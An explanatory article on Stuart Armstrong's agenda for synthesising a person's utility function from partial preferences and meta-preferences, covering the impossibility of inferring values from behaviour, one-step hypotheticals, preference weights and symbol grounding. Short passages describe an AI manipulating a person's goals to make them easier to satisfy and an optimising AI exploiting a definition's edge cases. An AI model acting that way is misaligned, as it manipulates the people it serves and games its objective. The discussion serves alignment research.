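# Synthesizing a utility function from partial preferences and meta-preferences

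## Why a person's values have to be assembled

Preference synthesis is the attempt to combine a person's many preferences, including her preferences about which of them should count, into a single ranking of possible worlds. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a detailed research agenda for doing this in June 2019. He wanted a ranking that an AI system could act on for the person's benefit, and he held that observing her behavior is not enough to produce one.

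Ruth, a hypothetical woman, would rather be rich than poor. She does not want to walk down the dark alley near her flat because she might be mugged, and she wishes she were more generous. These preferences rank three possible worlds differently. In world A, she is rich, keeps all her money and lives on a safe street. In world B, she lives on the same street but has given away half her money. In world C, she has given away nearly everything and moved to a cheap district, where her way home leads through a similar alley. Her wish for riches ranks A first, B second and C last. Her fear ranks A and B above C but does not rank A against B. Her wish to be generous, on the simplest reading, ranks C first and A last.

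Each preference is clear as far as it goes, but together they do not settle which world is best for Ruth. Someone has to decide how strongly each one counts, and how to treat her wish for generosity, which is partly a wish to have different preferences. The task is to combine these preferences into one ranking of these three worlds and all others.

### Orderings and utility functions

A preference ordering compares worlds in pairs, where a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Theorists usually require the ordering to be complete (it covers every pair) and transitive (if she prefers B to C and C to A, she prefers B to A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the study of such structures back to Aristotle's *Topics* and credits Sören Halldén (1957) and Georg Henrik von Wright (1963) with the first complete systems of preference logic. That logic usually concerns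 the preferences of rational individuals, whereas Ruth's current preferences are not even complete.

A utility function assigns a number u to each world, with u(B) greater than u(C) exactly when the person prefers B to C. Suppose Ruth's ranking came out as B, then C, then A, with utilities of 10, 4 and 0. In the sense that matters for synthesis, these numbers give the relative sizes of the gaps between worlds as well as their order, and the gaps determine her choices between gambles. She would prefer an even chance of A or B, which has an expected utility of 5, to getting C for certain, which has a utility of 4.

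Multiplying all three utilities by 5 and adding 3 gives 53, 23 and 3. The gamble now scores 28 against 23, so it is still preferred. Taking square roots of the original utilities keeps the worlds in the same order, but the gamble is no longer preferred, because it scores about 1.6 against 2. A utility function of this kind is therefore fixed only up to its scale and zero point. Multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant are the only changes that preserve what it expresses. This freedom is harmless with one function but becomes a problem when several are added together, because each has its own arbitrary scale.

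### Inferring preferences from behaviour

An obvious way to find out what Ruth wants is to watch what she does. In reinforcement learning, a designer gives a system a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000. The advantage over plain imitation is that a system with Ruth's goal can achieve it better than she does and can pursue it in new surroundings.

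People make systematic mistakes. They forget, plan only a few steps ahead, and fear a loss more than they welcome an equal gain. Many methods of inferring a person's values nevertheless assume that behaviour is optimal, or optimal apart from noise. In the usual model of noisy rationality, a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so serious errors are rare and errors have no pattern. If Ruth makes the same mistake every week, an observer who assumes random error will conclude that she likes the result. The observer needs to jointly infer Ruth's reward function and how she gets from it to her actions, including her biases.

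*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; published at NeurIPS 2018) proves that a person's behaviour alone cannot determine both her preferences and how rationally she acts on them. The paper represents a person as a pair made up of a planner p and a reward function R. The reward function gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a complete list of what the person does in each state. All of her rationality and irrationality is in the planner. A pair is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner, applied to that reward function, returns exactly what she does.

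Armstrong and Mindermann then assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. More data therefore could not resolve any remaining ambiguity.

### One choice and five explanations

Ruth stands at a corner at night. The alley is short and the main road is long, and she takes the main road. Five different planner-reward pairs account for that, with illustrative numbers in the rows marked plausible and reversed:

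| Explanation | Reward for the main road | Reward for the alley | What the planner does | Ruth's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | −0.1 (lost time) | −0.6 (risk of a mugging) | takes the highest reward | main road |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | takes the highest reward | main road |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest reward | main road |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | returns "main road" whatever the reward | main road |
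| Plausible, reversed | 0.1 | 0.6 | takes the lowest reward | main road |

The greedy explanation gives Ruth a perfect planner and a reward of 1 for whatever she does, so she never errs. If she misreads a sign one evening and ends up in the alley, the alley was what she wanted. In the anti-greedy explanation, Ruth hates everything she does, and her planner always picks what she hates most. In the indifferent explanation, nothing matters to her, and the planner contains all her behaviour as a fixed list. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three planner-reward pairs degenerate, and the same constructions work for any policy, however long.

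All five rows predict the same step at the corner, but an AI trying to serve Ruth would act very differently depending on which row it believed. It might have the alley lit if it believed the plausible reward, but it would steer her into the alley at night if it believed either of the negated rewards. If it believed the empty reward, it would have no reason to choose one action over another.

The general theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, namely the planner that ignores its input and returns the policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add a lower bound on an AI's worst-case regret, which they take from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Regret is the gap between the value that the best policy would achieve under a reward function and the value that the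 chosen policy achieves. Whatever policy an AI follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could incur under any reward function, and an AI that knows only Ruth's behaviour cannot rule out that reward function.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Results of this type, called No Free Lunch theorems, are common and usually worry nobody. No method can learn anything without assumptions, so the standard remedy is to add a mild one and favour the simpler hypotheses among those that fit. The anti-greedy Ruth looks like the sort of contrived hypothesis that Occam's razor should rule out.

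A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the degenerate pairs. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. If a planner and a reward fit Ruth, a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward outputs her policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, because short instructions produce them from it. The greedy pair, for example, requires little more than "reward 1 for what the policy does, 0 otherwise, then take the maximum". The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity for explanations that fit, and a rule that favours simplicity favours them.

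The reversed explanation, in which Ruth's values are the exact opposite of her true ones, is about as simple as the true explanation. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats a reward R as p would treat −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and describing the new pair takes just two more minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language. Somebody could devise a language in which the sensible account of Ruth has the code "0" and every rival is enormous. Their theorem covers languages that express the basic operations briefly, as ordinary ones do. They also try counting running time as well as length, but the indifferent pair keeps its low complexity, and so do the other two if planners may read the code of a reward function. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex would rule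 out the three standard pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

Another claim in the paper, that the account of Ruth people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, is only a conjecture. The evidence for it is indirect. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to specify how large every such bias is for her in every situation. It would also have to take a side where human judges disagree. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 about a well-known puzzle of choice under risk, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. These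 findings are good reasons to expect a long description, but they do not prove the conjecture. The conjecture is not very important, however, because if it is false, the reasonable account only ties with the degenerate ones for simplicity, so simplicity still does not single it out. The argument about reversed rewards does not use the conjecture.

Greater intelligence alone would not enable an AI to work out what people want. A sufficiently capable AI could learn to predict what Ruth will do and what she will say when asked about her wishes, but the proof already assumes perfect prediction. The AI would still need a reason to count some of her actions as mistakes and others as evidence of her goals, and its predictions do not provide one.

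### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share premises that go beyond observation and simplicity. They call these premises normative assumptions. Such assumptions are claims about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that no amount of observed behaviour could establish. They see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning already makes a normative assumption, that people are rational apart from random noise, but it is a bad one. They hope that with a small set of better assumptions, the rest could be learned from data.

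An appendix to their paper illustrates one candidate with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, which only a very unlikely hand would beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. Either she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she is attracted to Bob, has judged from his manner that she will probably lose, and wants to flatter him with a big win. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Now suppose an observer can read the procedure Alice follows. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it exceeds one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it falls below one half, she wants to flatter Bob. The observer can therefore distinguish two motives that look the same from her action alone, provided that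 the variable called "chance of winning" really does stand for that. Establishing this for a human Alice is a hard problem in its own right.

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong explained that the impossibility result led him to look for the right assumptions. He settled on a person's internal models, meaning how she pictures a situation and which outcomes in it she marks as good or bad, and built his agenda on them. Speech and action can both mislead. When Ruth lies about what she wants, for example, her words differ from what she internally models as the better option.

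A sceptic could answer that brain activity is ambiguous too, because it does not come with labels either. The theorem does not show this, since it concerns only policies, and facts about what goes on in Ruth's head are additional evidence. Still, treating those inner judgements as her preferences is a choice that no observation forces, and Armstrong presents it as one. In his post *conditional meta preferences*, he describes every such normative assumption as an attempt to spell out how preferences depend on physical facts.

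### From scattered judgements to a construction

Even granting the assumption, we don't get a ranking, because Ruth doesn't have one. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined. He considers only the last of these really hard to deal with. Compromise can resolve most contradictions, since few preferences are exact opposites. Change matters less if the procedure looks at a person's values over one short period.

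Armstrong and Mindermann show in a second appendix why an AI needs a safeguard against manipulating people. An AI may be almost sure of a person's real goals but still assign a small probability to her wanting whatever it could make her pursue. Changing her goals may then be the AI's best option by its own estimate, if the new goal is easy enough to satisfy. Armstrong thinks designers can limit this by restricting a system's influence over its own learning process.

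Underdefinition is different because there is no existing preference to protect or reconcile. Armstrong's example is an elected leader who begins to govern in an authoritarian way. Citizens believe they should resist tyranny, but also that they should put up with an elected government they dislike until the next vote. The new case has features of both. Many citizens have no preference about it until they think it through, and the preference they form then depends on which facts they learn first. Ruth is in the same position with nearly every possible world. This is why Armstrong speaks of synthesising a utility function rather than discovering one.

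Armstrong developed the idea over a series of blog posts. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he dropped his earlier working assumption that human values are complete and consistent, and set the goal of extracting one consistent reward function from the inconsistent values of a single human. He put aside conflicts between different humans as the easier case. Other posts supplied parts of the method, and his terms changed along the way. *Partial preferences and models* replaced "proto-preferences" and "model fragments" with the vocabulary he has kept. On 17 June 2019 he combined the parts in the agenda, labelled version 0.9. In a later post, *Full toy model for preference learning*, he applied the procedure to a simple invented agent. By the time of his 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he was working on what to do when the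 concepts behind a goal break down, as the concept of the ether did in physics. This is a more general form of the problem of underdefinition.

The procedure begins with partial preferences, which are judgements inside a person's mental model that compare a few situations on one feature and hold everything else fixed. One of Ruth's is "rich rather than poor". An investigator draws them out with one-step hypotheticals, questions short enough not to create the preference they ask about, and gives each preference a weight according to its strength relative to her others. The next step, symbol grounding, establishes what "rich" or "alley" in Ruth's model refers to in the world. The procedure then extends each comparison into a ranking of all possible worlds on the same feature. Ruth's fear of the alley, for example, might become a ranking of worlds by how much violence and theft they contain.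 The procedure normalises these rankings to a common scale and adds them up by weight. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about what one should prefer, raise or lower the weights. The result is a single function for one person at one time, which Armstrong writes U_H. He requires only that it be adequate, meaning good enough and free of disasters. It is open to dispute whether the result should be a utility function.

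Armstrong sorts a person's preferences into six kinds, because the procedure treats them differently:

- Preferences about the world, such as Ruth's wish that nobody in her city were poor.
- Identity preferences, about what sort of person one is or what one does oneself. Wanting to understand black holes is one of these; wanting somebody to understand them is a preference about the world.
- Meta-preferences about other preferences. Ruth may be afraid of flying and want that fear to count for less.
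- Synthesis meta-preferences, about the procedure of combination. A philosopher might want simple preferences to receive extra weight.
- Self-referential and contradictory preferences, such as "penalise all simple meta-preferences", which is itself a simple meta-preference.
- Preferences about the outcome of the synthesis as a whole, for example that it should leave room for moral growth.

Some preferences fit more than one category. "I want to be more generous" may concern the kind of person Ruth is, or the weight that giving should have among her preferences. World and identity preferences are the terms of the sum, and the two kinds of meta-preference adjust the weights and the method. Preferences about the outcome serve mainly as a check on the design. The agenda has no method for handling self-referential preferences, which Armstrong lists among the open problems.

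In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong divided the work into finding the internal models and combining their contents. He said that people tend to have strong opinions about the combining, but that the finding matters more because it determines what there is to combine. The finding is also more empirical and would draw on neuroscience. He described his approach as direct, "doing everything the hard way", in contrast to proposals that rely on a proxy, such as shutting a wise philosopher in a room for 500 years and adopting his conclusions. He defended the hard way by arguing that any AI that truly shares human values must have solved nearly all of these problems, directly or indirectly, though he conceded that much of that claim depends on the word "indirectly".

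When he published the agenda, Armstrong put the chance that it could lead to a safe AI at more than 10%, and the chance that some of its ideas would prove very useful to other methods at 95%. Both figures are personal judgements, not calculations, and the second does not depend on the construction as a whole succeeding. He saw many gaps in the implementation but no large ones in the concept. He cautioned that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who expected to make major progress on artificial intelligence in one summer, could with some justification have said the same about their plan.

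## Partial preferences

Ruth's reluctance to walk down the alley is a partial preference. She imagines herself in the alley or on the main road, with everything else in the world the same. Armstrong counts any judgement of this form, including the thought that an action was a mistake or that somebody is dangerous. Most partial preferences compare two situations, but he allows them to compare a few more. Someone might want to see a superhero film with Alan, settle for Beth and refuse to go with Carol, which amounts to a small set of pairwise preferences.

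A program cannot collect and combine these judgements without a precise definition of them. Armstrong tried three in 2019.

### Foreground and background

In *Partial preferences and models*, Armstrong described each world by the values of a long list of variables. The foreground variables are the ones the person is thinking about, and the background variables are the rest. A partial preference consists of two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and the judgement that for every background z, the world made of y⁺ and z is better than the world made of y⁻ and z.

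His own example was deciding whether to run or walk home. The foreground might be how tired he is, or only whether he will be on time to meet a friend. Sweden's GDP, the number of deaths from malaria and the distance of the Voyager 2 probe from Earth belong to the background. They are irrelevant only within a normal range, because he would run if Voyager 2 were about to land on his head. His beliefs about the background need not be accurate. Whether he thinks malaria kills thousands of people or millions makes no difference to how he gets home.

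A reader asked whether this just meant that the foreground variables are the direct causes of the decision. Armstrong replied that the two accounts are close as long as the background stays in its standard range. Outside that range, the person could reverse his decision if he knew an extreme fact, such as that moral and immoral groups had bet billions on what he would do.

The definition could not express the simple thought that "the more people smile, the better the world is" as a single preference. Each preference has exactly two foreground values, so it can rank three smiling people above two, but not also two above one. Covering every number from zero to a hundred would take a hundred preferences, although the person has only one idea in mind.

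### Orderings of worlds

In July 2019, Armstrong redefined a partial preference as a preorder on worlds. A preorder is a transitive relation, read here as "at least as good as", that holds between every world and itself. It does not have to rank every pair of worlds. Write w(n, v) for a world in which n people smile and v describes everything else. The preference about smiling ranks w(n + 1, v) above w(n, v) for every n. It leaves two worlds unranked if they differ in v.

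Preorders can also contain cycles. Armstrong's example is the opinion that Australian cities get nicer as one goes clockwise along the coast. On that view, Melbourne is nicer than Sydney, Adelaide is nicer than Melbourne, and the comparisons continue through Perth, Darwin and Brisbane back to Sydney. Transitivity then makes every city at least as nice as every other, so the preorder treats them all as equal and loses the original opinion.

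Armstrong expected circular preferences to be rare. His main objection to preorders was that they allow far too many structures. A preorder can rank one world above two others that aren't ranked against each other, and rank each of those above a tangle of further worlds. Turning a preorder like this into a utility function takes a complicated optimisation. He told a reader of *Partial preferences and models* that a preorder could express everything he wanted but was "a lot less intuitive for how humans model things".

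### A map from each world to a worse one

Armstrong's third definition, in *Toy model piece #4* (September 2019), starts from a finite set of worlds, each a universe with its whole history. A partial preference is a map, l, that takes some of these worlds and sends each to a world that is worse in the respect the person has in mind. The map is one-to-one, so it never sends two worlds to the same one. He interprets l as the key change in features that explains the difference in ranking.

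If a person prefers a chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin, the map applies to every world in which they get the ice cream and replaces the ice cream with the kick. It does not apply to the resulting worlds, so each comparison is a chain of two worlds, and the definition gives the same result as the foreground-and-background definition.

The preference "one more person is better" needs longer chains. Here l removes one person from a world, and it can then remove another from the result. In a village with room for three, the chain runs from three inhabitants to two, one and none. It can't extend further in either direction, because the village is full at one end and empty at the other.

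The population example also showed that the foreground-and-background definition implicitly assumes every foreground value can go with every background. Armstrong compares an idyllic village, a population confined to Earth and a civilisation spread across the stars that includes many uploaded minds. The village might hold thousands of people and the Earth trillions, while the civilisation's population would require scientific notation. A village of a trillion people is not a possible world. The map avoids this problem because each setting has its own chain, which can be any length.

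Chains can still close into cycles, as they would for the Australian cities if l moved a person one city anticlockwise. The procedure treats all worlds in a cycle as equally good, so the map is no improvement on the preorder in this respect. The map does exclude branching, because each world has at most one world directly below it and one directly above. A reader pointed out that Armstrong could have used a preorder made only of separate chains and cycles. Armstrong agreed that the two were equivalent but said the map was closer to what people seem to have in their minds.

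Another reader raised a puzzle about the ban on branching. If somebody prefers apples to bananas and to peaches, the map would have to send the apple world to both the banana world and the peach world, but a map gives only one result for each input. Putting the three fruits in one chain would not help, because the chain would rank bananas against peaches, which the person has not done. She does not need to, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who knows that she prefers one of five objects to the others can choose without ranking the remaining four.

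Armstrong answered by splitting the statement into two partial preferences, apples over bananas and apples over peaches. The reader then wondered whether the mistake had been to treat any simple sentence about preferences as a single partial preference. The split works, but each preference has its own weight, so when the procedure adds them up, it will usually rank bananas and peaches unequally. If she strongly prefers apples to bananas but only slightly prefers apples to peaches, peaches will probably rank above bananas, although she has never compared them.

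### One-step hypotheticals

At any moment a person is using one or two mental models, or none that involves a preference. While Ruth is cooking dinner, she has no active view about alleys, generosity or politics. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong compares these inactive views to a translator's knowledge of a language, which is hard to reach by introspection but comes to mind as soon as the translator hears a sentence.

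He therefore defines a person's preferences partly by what she would think if something prompted her. A hypothetical, in his sense, is a short intervention, such as a friend's question, an email or an item on a television in the background, that causes her to use a mental model and make a judgement within it, even if she says nothing. For each possible intervention in a short period, perhaps a week, she would make a particular judgement if that intervention came first. An investigator wants to know the full list of these judgements.

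Armstrong proposes that an AI estimate the list from whatever evidence it has, since nobody could ask a real person all these questions. The condition that each intervention comes first is meant to stop earlier questions from changing the person's values. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), Armstrong considers questions about a person's attitude to a violin and estimates that the questioner could ask one or two before the attitude changed and distorted the later answers.

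The questions can still be new to her. Armstrong suggests asking whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe of them, or presenting a philosophical thought experiment she hasn't encountered. He calls this a minimal version of coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A one-step hypothetical elicits only her first reaction to an unfamiliar case, without changing her. "Imagine that you and your family are in space" is acceptable, but a long description that could sway her is not.

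One reader of the violin example suggested that the original answer might be the unreliable one, rather than the later ones. Ruth might immediately say that Neanderthals should have no rights, then feel ashamed of that answer after thinking for ten minutes. Armstrong's method can account for her later view only indirectly, through a meta-preference such as "I want to act on my considered views". Relying on first reactions reduces the risk of manipulation but also loses some of what a person learns by thinking.

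### Simple and composite preferences

Some short questions set off long trains of thought. Armstrong imagines that a relic said to be part of the True Cross is in danger during the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. He asks whether ten firefighters should go in to save it if there is a 10% chance that all of them would die.

He writes out his own reasoning. He does not believe the relic is genuine, but he values it as a medieval object with a long history. But he hardly misses the historical objects that earlier generations lost, so he suspects he is favouring the status quo. Millions of people might appreciate the relic in future, and many believers and French citizens would hate to lose it. He considers a 10% chance of ten deaths roughly as bad as one certain death. Firefighters accept such risks as part of their job, though they are probably young and have many years to lose. He concludes that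 the relic is not worth the risk, but says that a lower risk or a more valuable object would change his mind.

Armstrong does not count this conclusion as a partial preference, because no single model in his head contains it. He calls it composite, since it combines several simple preferences, about history, other people's satisfaction and years of life, with meta-preferences about which considerations to include and how to correct for bias. Someone else might answer the same question with a simple preference, by forming one model and making one comparison. They might think that no mere object is worth a human life, or that something millions have worshipped is easily worth ten.

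An investigator who added both Armstrong's conclusion and the preferences behind it to the sum would count his love of history and his concern for the firefighters twice. Knowing only the conclusion is not enough to avoid this, because Armstrong and the person who thinks no object is worth a life both say no, but for different reasons. The investigator has to follow their reasoning to tell the two cases apart.

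*Full toy model for preference learning* gives a clearer example, a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. If asked to compare a red cube in the correct bin with one on the conveyor belt, the robot combines two simple comparisons, bin against floor and floor against belt.

### Weight

Ruth wants both to save time and to avoid the alley, and her choice of route depends on the relative weights of the two preferences. Doubling all her weights would not change her choice.

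*One-step hypothetical preferences* expresses a judgement as a single number attached to an ordered pair of states. In the first state of Armstrong's example, X is sleeping with Y, but A wrongly believes that Y is sleeping with Z. In the second, A knows the truth. A person who values honesty gives the pair a negative number because the first state is worse, and swapping the states reverses the sign. The size of the number is the weight, which Armstrong describes as "difficult-to-define". All the steps within one partial preference have the same weight. If somebody cares more about the first smile in a room than about the tenth, Armstrong would record two preferences.

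*Full toy model for preference learning* suggests measuring weights by having the robot answer the same question in many phrasings. Its answers vary in strength, so each preference gets a mean weight and a standard deviation. If Ruth's aversion to the alley were 7, 5, 6, 8 and 4 across five phrasings, its weight would be 6 with a standard deviation of about 1.4. This assumes that she can report strength on a consistent scale. A commenter on the post doubted that people can do this when the quantities differ by several orders of magnitude, and added that people are often unaware of the difficulty.

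Another approach is to look at what a person gives up. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong argues that designers should copy how a person actually trades one preference off against another, rather than decide this in advance. If Ruth will walk ten extra minutes to avoid the alley but not forty, avoiding it is worth between ten and forty minutes to her. But this estimate relies on behaviour, so the impossibility theorem applies to it. Ruth may take the longer route out of habit, and an investigator would have to know what she was thinking when she chose it before using the detour to measure her fear.

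Repeated measurement also conflicts with the rule about first reactions. Five phrasings require five questions, and Armstrong estimates that only the first one or two answers would be unaffected by the questioning. His definition avoids the conflict because each question is asked first in its own hypothetical week. A real investigator has only one such week, so most of the weights would have to come from a predictive model of the person.

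### Conditional preferences and distant situations

A reader of *One-step hypothetical preferences* objected that he might prefer an apple to an orange today and the reverse tomorrow, which seems to give one pair of states two opposite signs. Armstrong regards this as a conditional preference. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* covers such cases, including a person who likes apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or who wants an orange only because she has eaten apples for days. She can also be wrong about her future tastes and say today that she will want an apple tomorrow, but then want an orange. Armstrong calls this a known problem with one-step hypotheticals and a strong practical reason to assess preferences over a period of time.

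Conditional preferences can also leave a person's values open to persuasion. Someone who says "if I hear a convincing argument for X, I want to prefer X" lets anyone with a long and clever argument change her values. Under the research agenda, a conditional preference counts only if a short stream of information could satisfy its condition without being likely to manipulate her. Such preferences carry more weight when they fit a consistent account of who the person is or wants to be.

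Ruth's judgements about situations far from her present life are harder to interpret. Suppose she is financially comfortable now, and the investigator wants to know what she would prefer if she were poor. He could use the judgement she would make once she was poor, or her present prediction of that judgement. *Models of preferences in distant situations* discards her prediction if it rests on false beliefs about poverty, and otherwise accepts it as a correct reading of what she wants now. Armstrong is wary of using the judgement she would make when poor, because she does not hold it now and may never do so, and because it could depend on whether she became poor through medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment. An AI that could choose how she became poor could also choose which of the resulting preferences she had.

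The agenda gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world in which plants are conscious. Ordinary concepts may no longer fit, since a conscious plant might not be a plant in the usual sense. People also misjudge how they would feel, often expecting the satisfaction of success to last when it would soon fade. Armstrong also suggests slightly penalising ambiguous extreme situations themselves, so that the synthesised utility function favours avoiding them unless something else outweighs the penalty.

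He says the lower weight is an assumption of the procedure, not a fact about the person, who may be completely certain. A devout believer might care more about hell than about anything else in her life, and would have good reason to object to the lower weight.

### Whether the preferences exist before the question

One reader of the agenda argued that partial preferences don't exist in the brain before someone asks about them. He said he has no model of the choice between tea and coffee, and no preference, until somebody offers them. The question makes him invent a model, perhaps of a large coffee and a small tea, and a different wording would have produced a different one. In his view, Armstrong had moved the complexity of human values into "mental models" and then assumed that they were stable and already present in the brain.

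Armstrong replied that the person may have existing tastes that settle the matter, a general liking for pleasure, or meta-preferences about how to handle future choices. Finding where the models are located is part of the work on symbol grounding. Armstrong's reply is reasonable for drinks, because a new choice can draw on old tastes, but less convincing for Neanderthal rights, where a person may have several relevant principles and no settled view of which applies. When another reader asked whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose, Armstrong answered "a bit of both". He expected the answers to be contradictory but not random, and thought it would be informative to see which wordings led to which answers.

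That reader also worried that a person who had answered at random might later defend the answer to stay consistent. Armstrong pointed out that most of the questions would never be asked, so there would be nothing to defend. This protects Ruth, but the AI would still record the preference that the question would have created. The definition is best understood as a claim about dispositions. Ruth may be disposed to choose tea before anyone offers it, just as glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Her disposition is useful to the procedure only if it is reasonably stable, which experiments can test.

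The anchoring experiment, in which an irrelevant number affected how much people would pay for goods, is a problem for weights in particular. The participants may well have wanted the goods beforehand, but how strongly they wanted them depended partly on the questioning.

Moral judgements vary too. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. Their samples had fewer than 50 people. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 1,410 participants and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions.

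Each session contained 60 comparisons between hypothetical patients. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life to be gained, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. For each of these, the researchers identified the patient a participant chose most often and calculated the share of her answers that differed from that choice. The average share ranged from 6% to 20% across the comparisons, and was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

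A participant who tossed a coin every time would score between 34% and 38% on this measure, given six to ten answers per comparison. People's choices were therefore far from random overall, but on the hardest comparisons their scores were more than half what coin tossing would produce.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes were not just noise, because they were more common when a participant found the comparison difficult, used more features or took longer to decide. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because a person with fixed values who made small random errors would also change her answers most often in close cases.

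These questions ask for composite preferences in Armstrong's sense, because participants must balance up to eight considerations. An unstable answer therefore does not show that the simple preferences behind it are unstable. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each participant's answers in each session to estimate how much each feature mattered to them. They then split the participants at the median for stability of answers, and again for stability of models. In 55 people, the answers were relatively unstable but the models were not, which is what Armstrong would hope to find. In 153 people, both were relatively unstable, and the importance they gave to different features shifted considerably between sessions. Some of that shift may be an artefact, because models fitted to 60 noisy answers will differ even if the person's preferences have not changed.

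Among the 196 people with relatively stable answers, many came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. Tired participants may have stopped reading everything, in which case the early answers are the better guide. Or participants may have been working out what they thought, as Hoeffler and Ariely proposed in 1999 for people who make repeated choices, in which case the later answers are better. One-step hypotheticals would keep the early answers either way. Because the study recorded mostly choices, its data cannot show which explanation is right, and Keswani and colleagues call for methods that also collect people's reasons.

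## Symbol grounding: what a preference is about

Ruth would rather be rich than poor. Before a procedure can rank worlds by that preference, someone has to work out what represents "rich" in her brain and what it refers to in the world. The same goes for "I" and for the imagined alternative in which she is poor. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. They usually ask whether a symbol in a machine or brain can mean anything at all. John Searle, for example, denied that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature. Armstrong has the narrower aim of establishing what a particular variable in Ruth's head refers to, and in which surroundings, well enough to interpret her partial preferences.

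### A test based on prediction

*Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, one of the posts on which Armstrong based the agenda, offers a deliberately simple definition. A variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a variable x in the world, within a given set of environments, if and only if knowing X allows one to predict x well in those environments. One measure of this is mutual information, the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about x:

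I(X; x) = H(x) − H(x | X)

Here H(x) is the uncertainty about x, in bits, before learning X, and H(x | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose a room is equally likely to be warm or cold, so H(x) is one bit. A thermostat that is always right removes the whole bit. If it is wrong one time in ten, whether the room is warm or cold, it removes about 0.53 of a bit. If its thermometer sits in the sun and reads "warm" all day, the thermostat removes none of the uncertainty.

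Armstrong compares the thermostat with a person and an idealised superintelligent robot, both determined to report the correct temperature. In a laboratory, all three have an internal variable that predicts the temperature almost perfectly. In ordinary surroundings, the thermostat begins to fail. A person would move a sunlit thermometer into the shade, but the thermostat cannot correct its reading. Its variable still predicts the current in its wire well, so Armstrong concludes that it measures current rather than temperature. A clever adversary could fool the person too, and even the robot would fail in some environments.

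On this account, saying that the thermostat doesn't understand temperature means naming an environment where it gets the temperature wrong. Any claim that a symbol is grounded therefore has to specify the environments it covers.

Armstrong also considers the feeling that "it's hot here", which predicts temperature badly because a fever or anger can also produce it. Yet the concept of temperature grew out of that feeling. He told AXRP that the old concept has two direct descendants, the physicist's temperature and the neuroscience of how heat feels. If Ruth likes a warm room, an investigator has to decide which of the two she cares about, and prediction alone will not settle it because her preference predates the distinction.

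### Features that vary together

If engineers train a neural network on pictures of black cats and white dogs, its output predicts "cat" and "black" equally well. Armstrong says there is no fact about which of the two the output represents, because the words are synonyms within those pictures. Telling them apart would require a picture of a white cat or a black dog.

He uses "web of connotations" for the concepts that vary with a given concept in ordinary experience. For Ruth, "rich" goes with a large bank balance, a comfortable flat, free time and other people's respect. As long as these usually rise and fall together, nobody needs to know which of them her symbol refers to. The agenda relies on this correlation. Most partial preferences concern ordinary life, where choosing one strongly correlated feature rather than another makes little difference.

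The web changes as the world does. "Gives birth to live young" is part of the web for "cat" today, but it might stop being part of it within a century or so if most cats come from artificial wombs.

Correlations can also break because an AI acts on them. A system that took "rich" to mean a large bank balance could give Ruth billions in a currency that buys nothing. Armstrong argues in *Value generalisation theory of change*, a 2026 post, that an optimising AI will seek out such cases, because a definition's edge cases make it easiest to get a high score without the intended result. A correlation that has held for a person's whole life may therefore fail soon after an AI starts pursuing one of the two correlated things.

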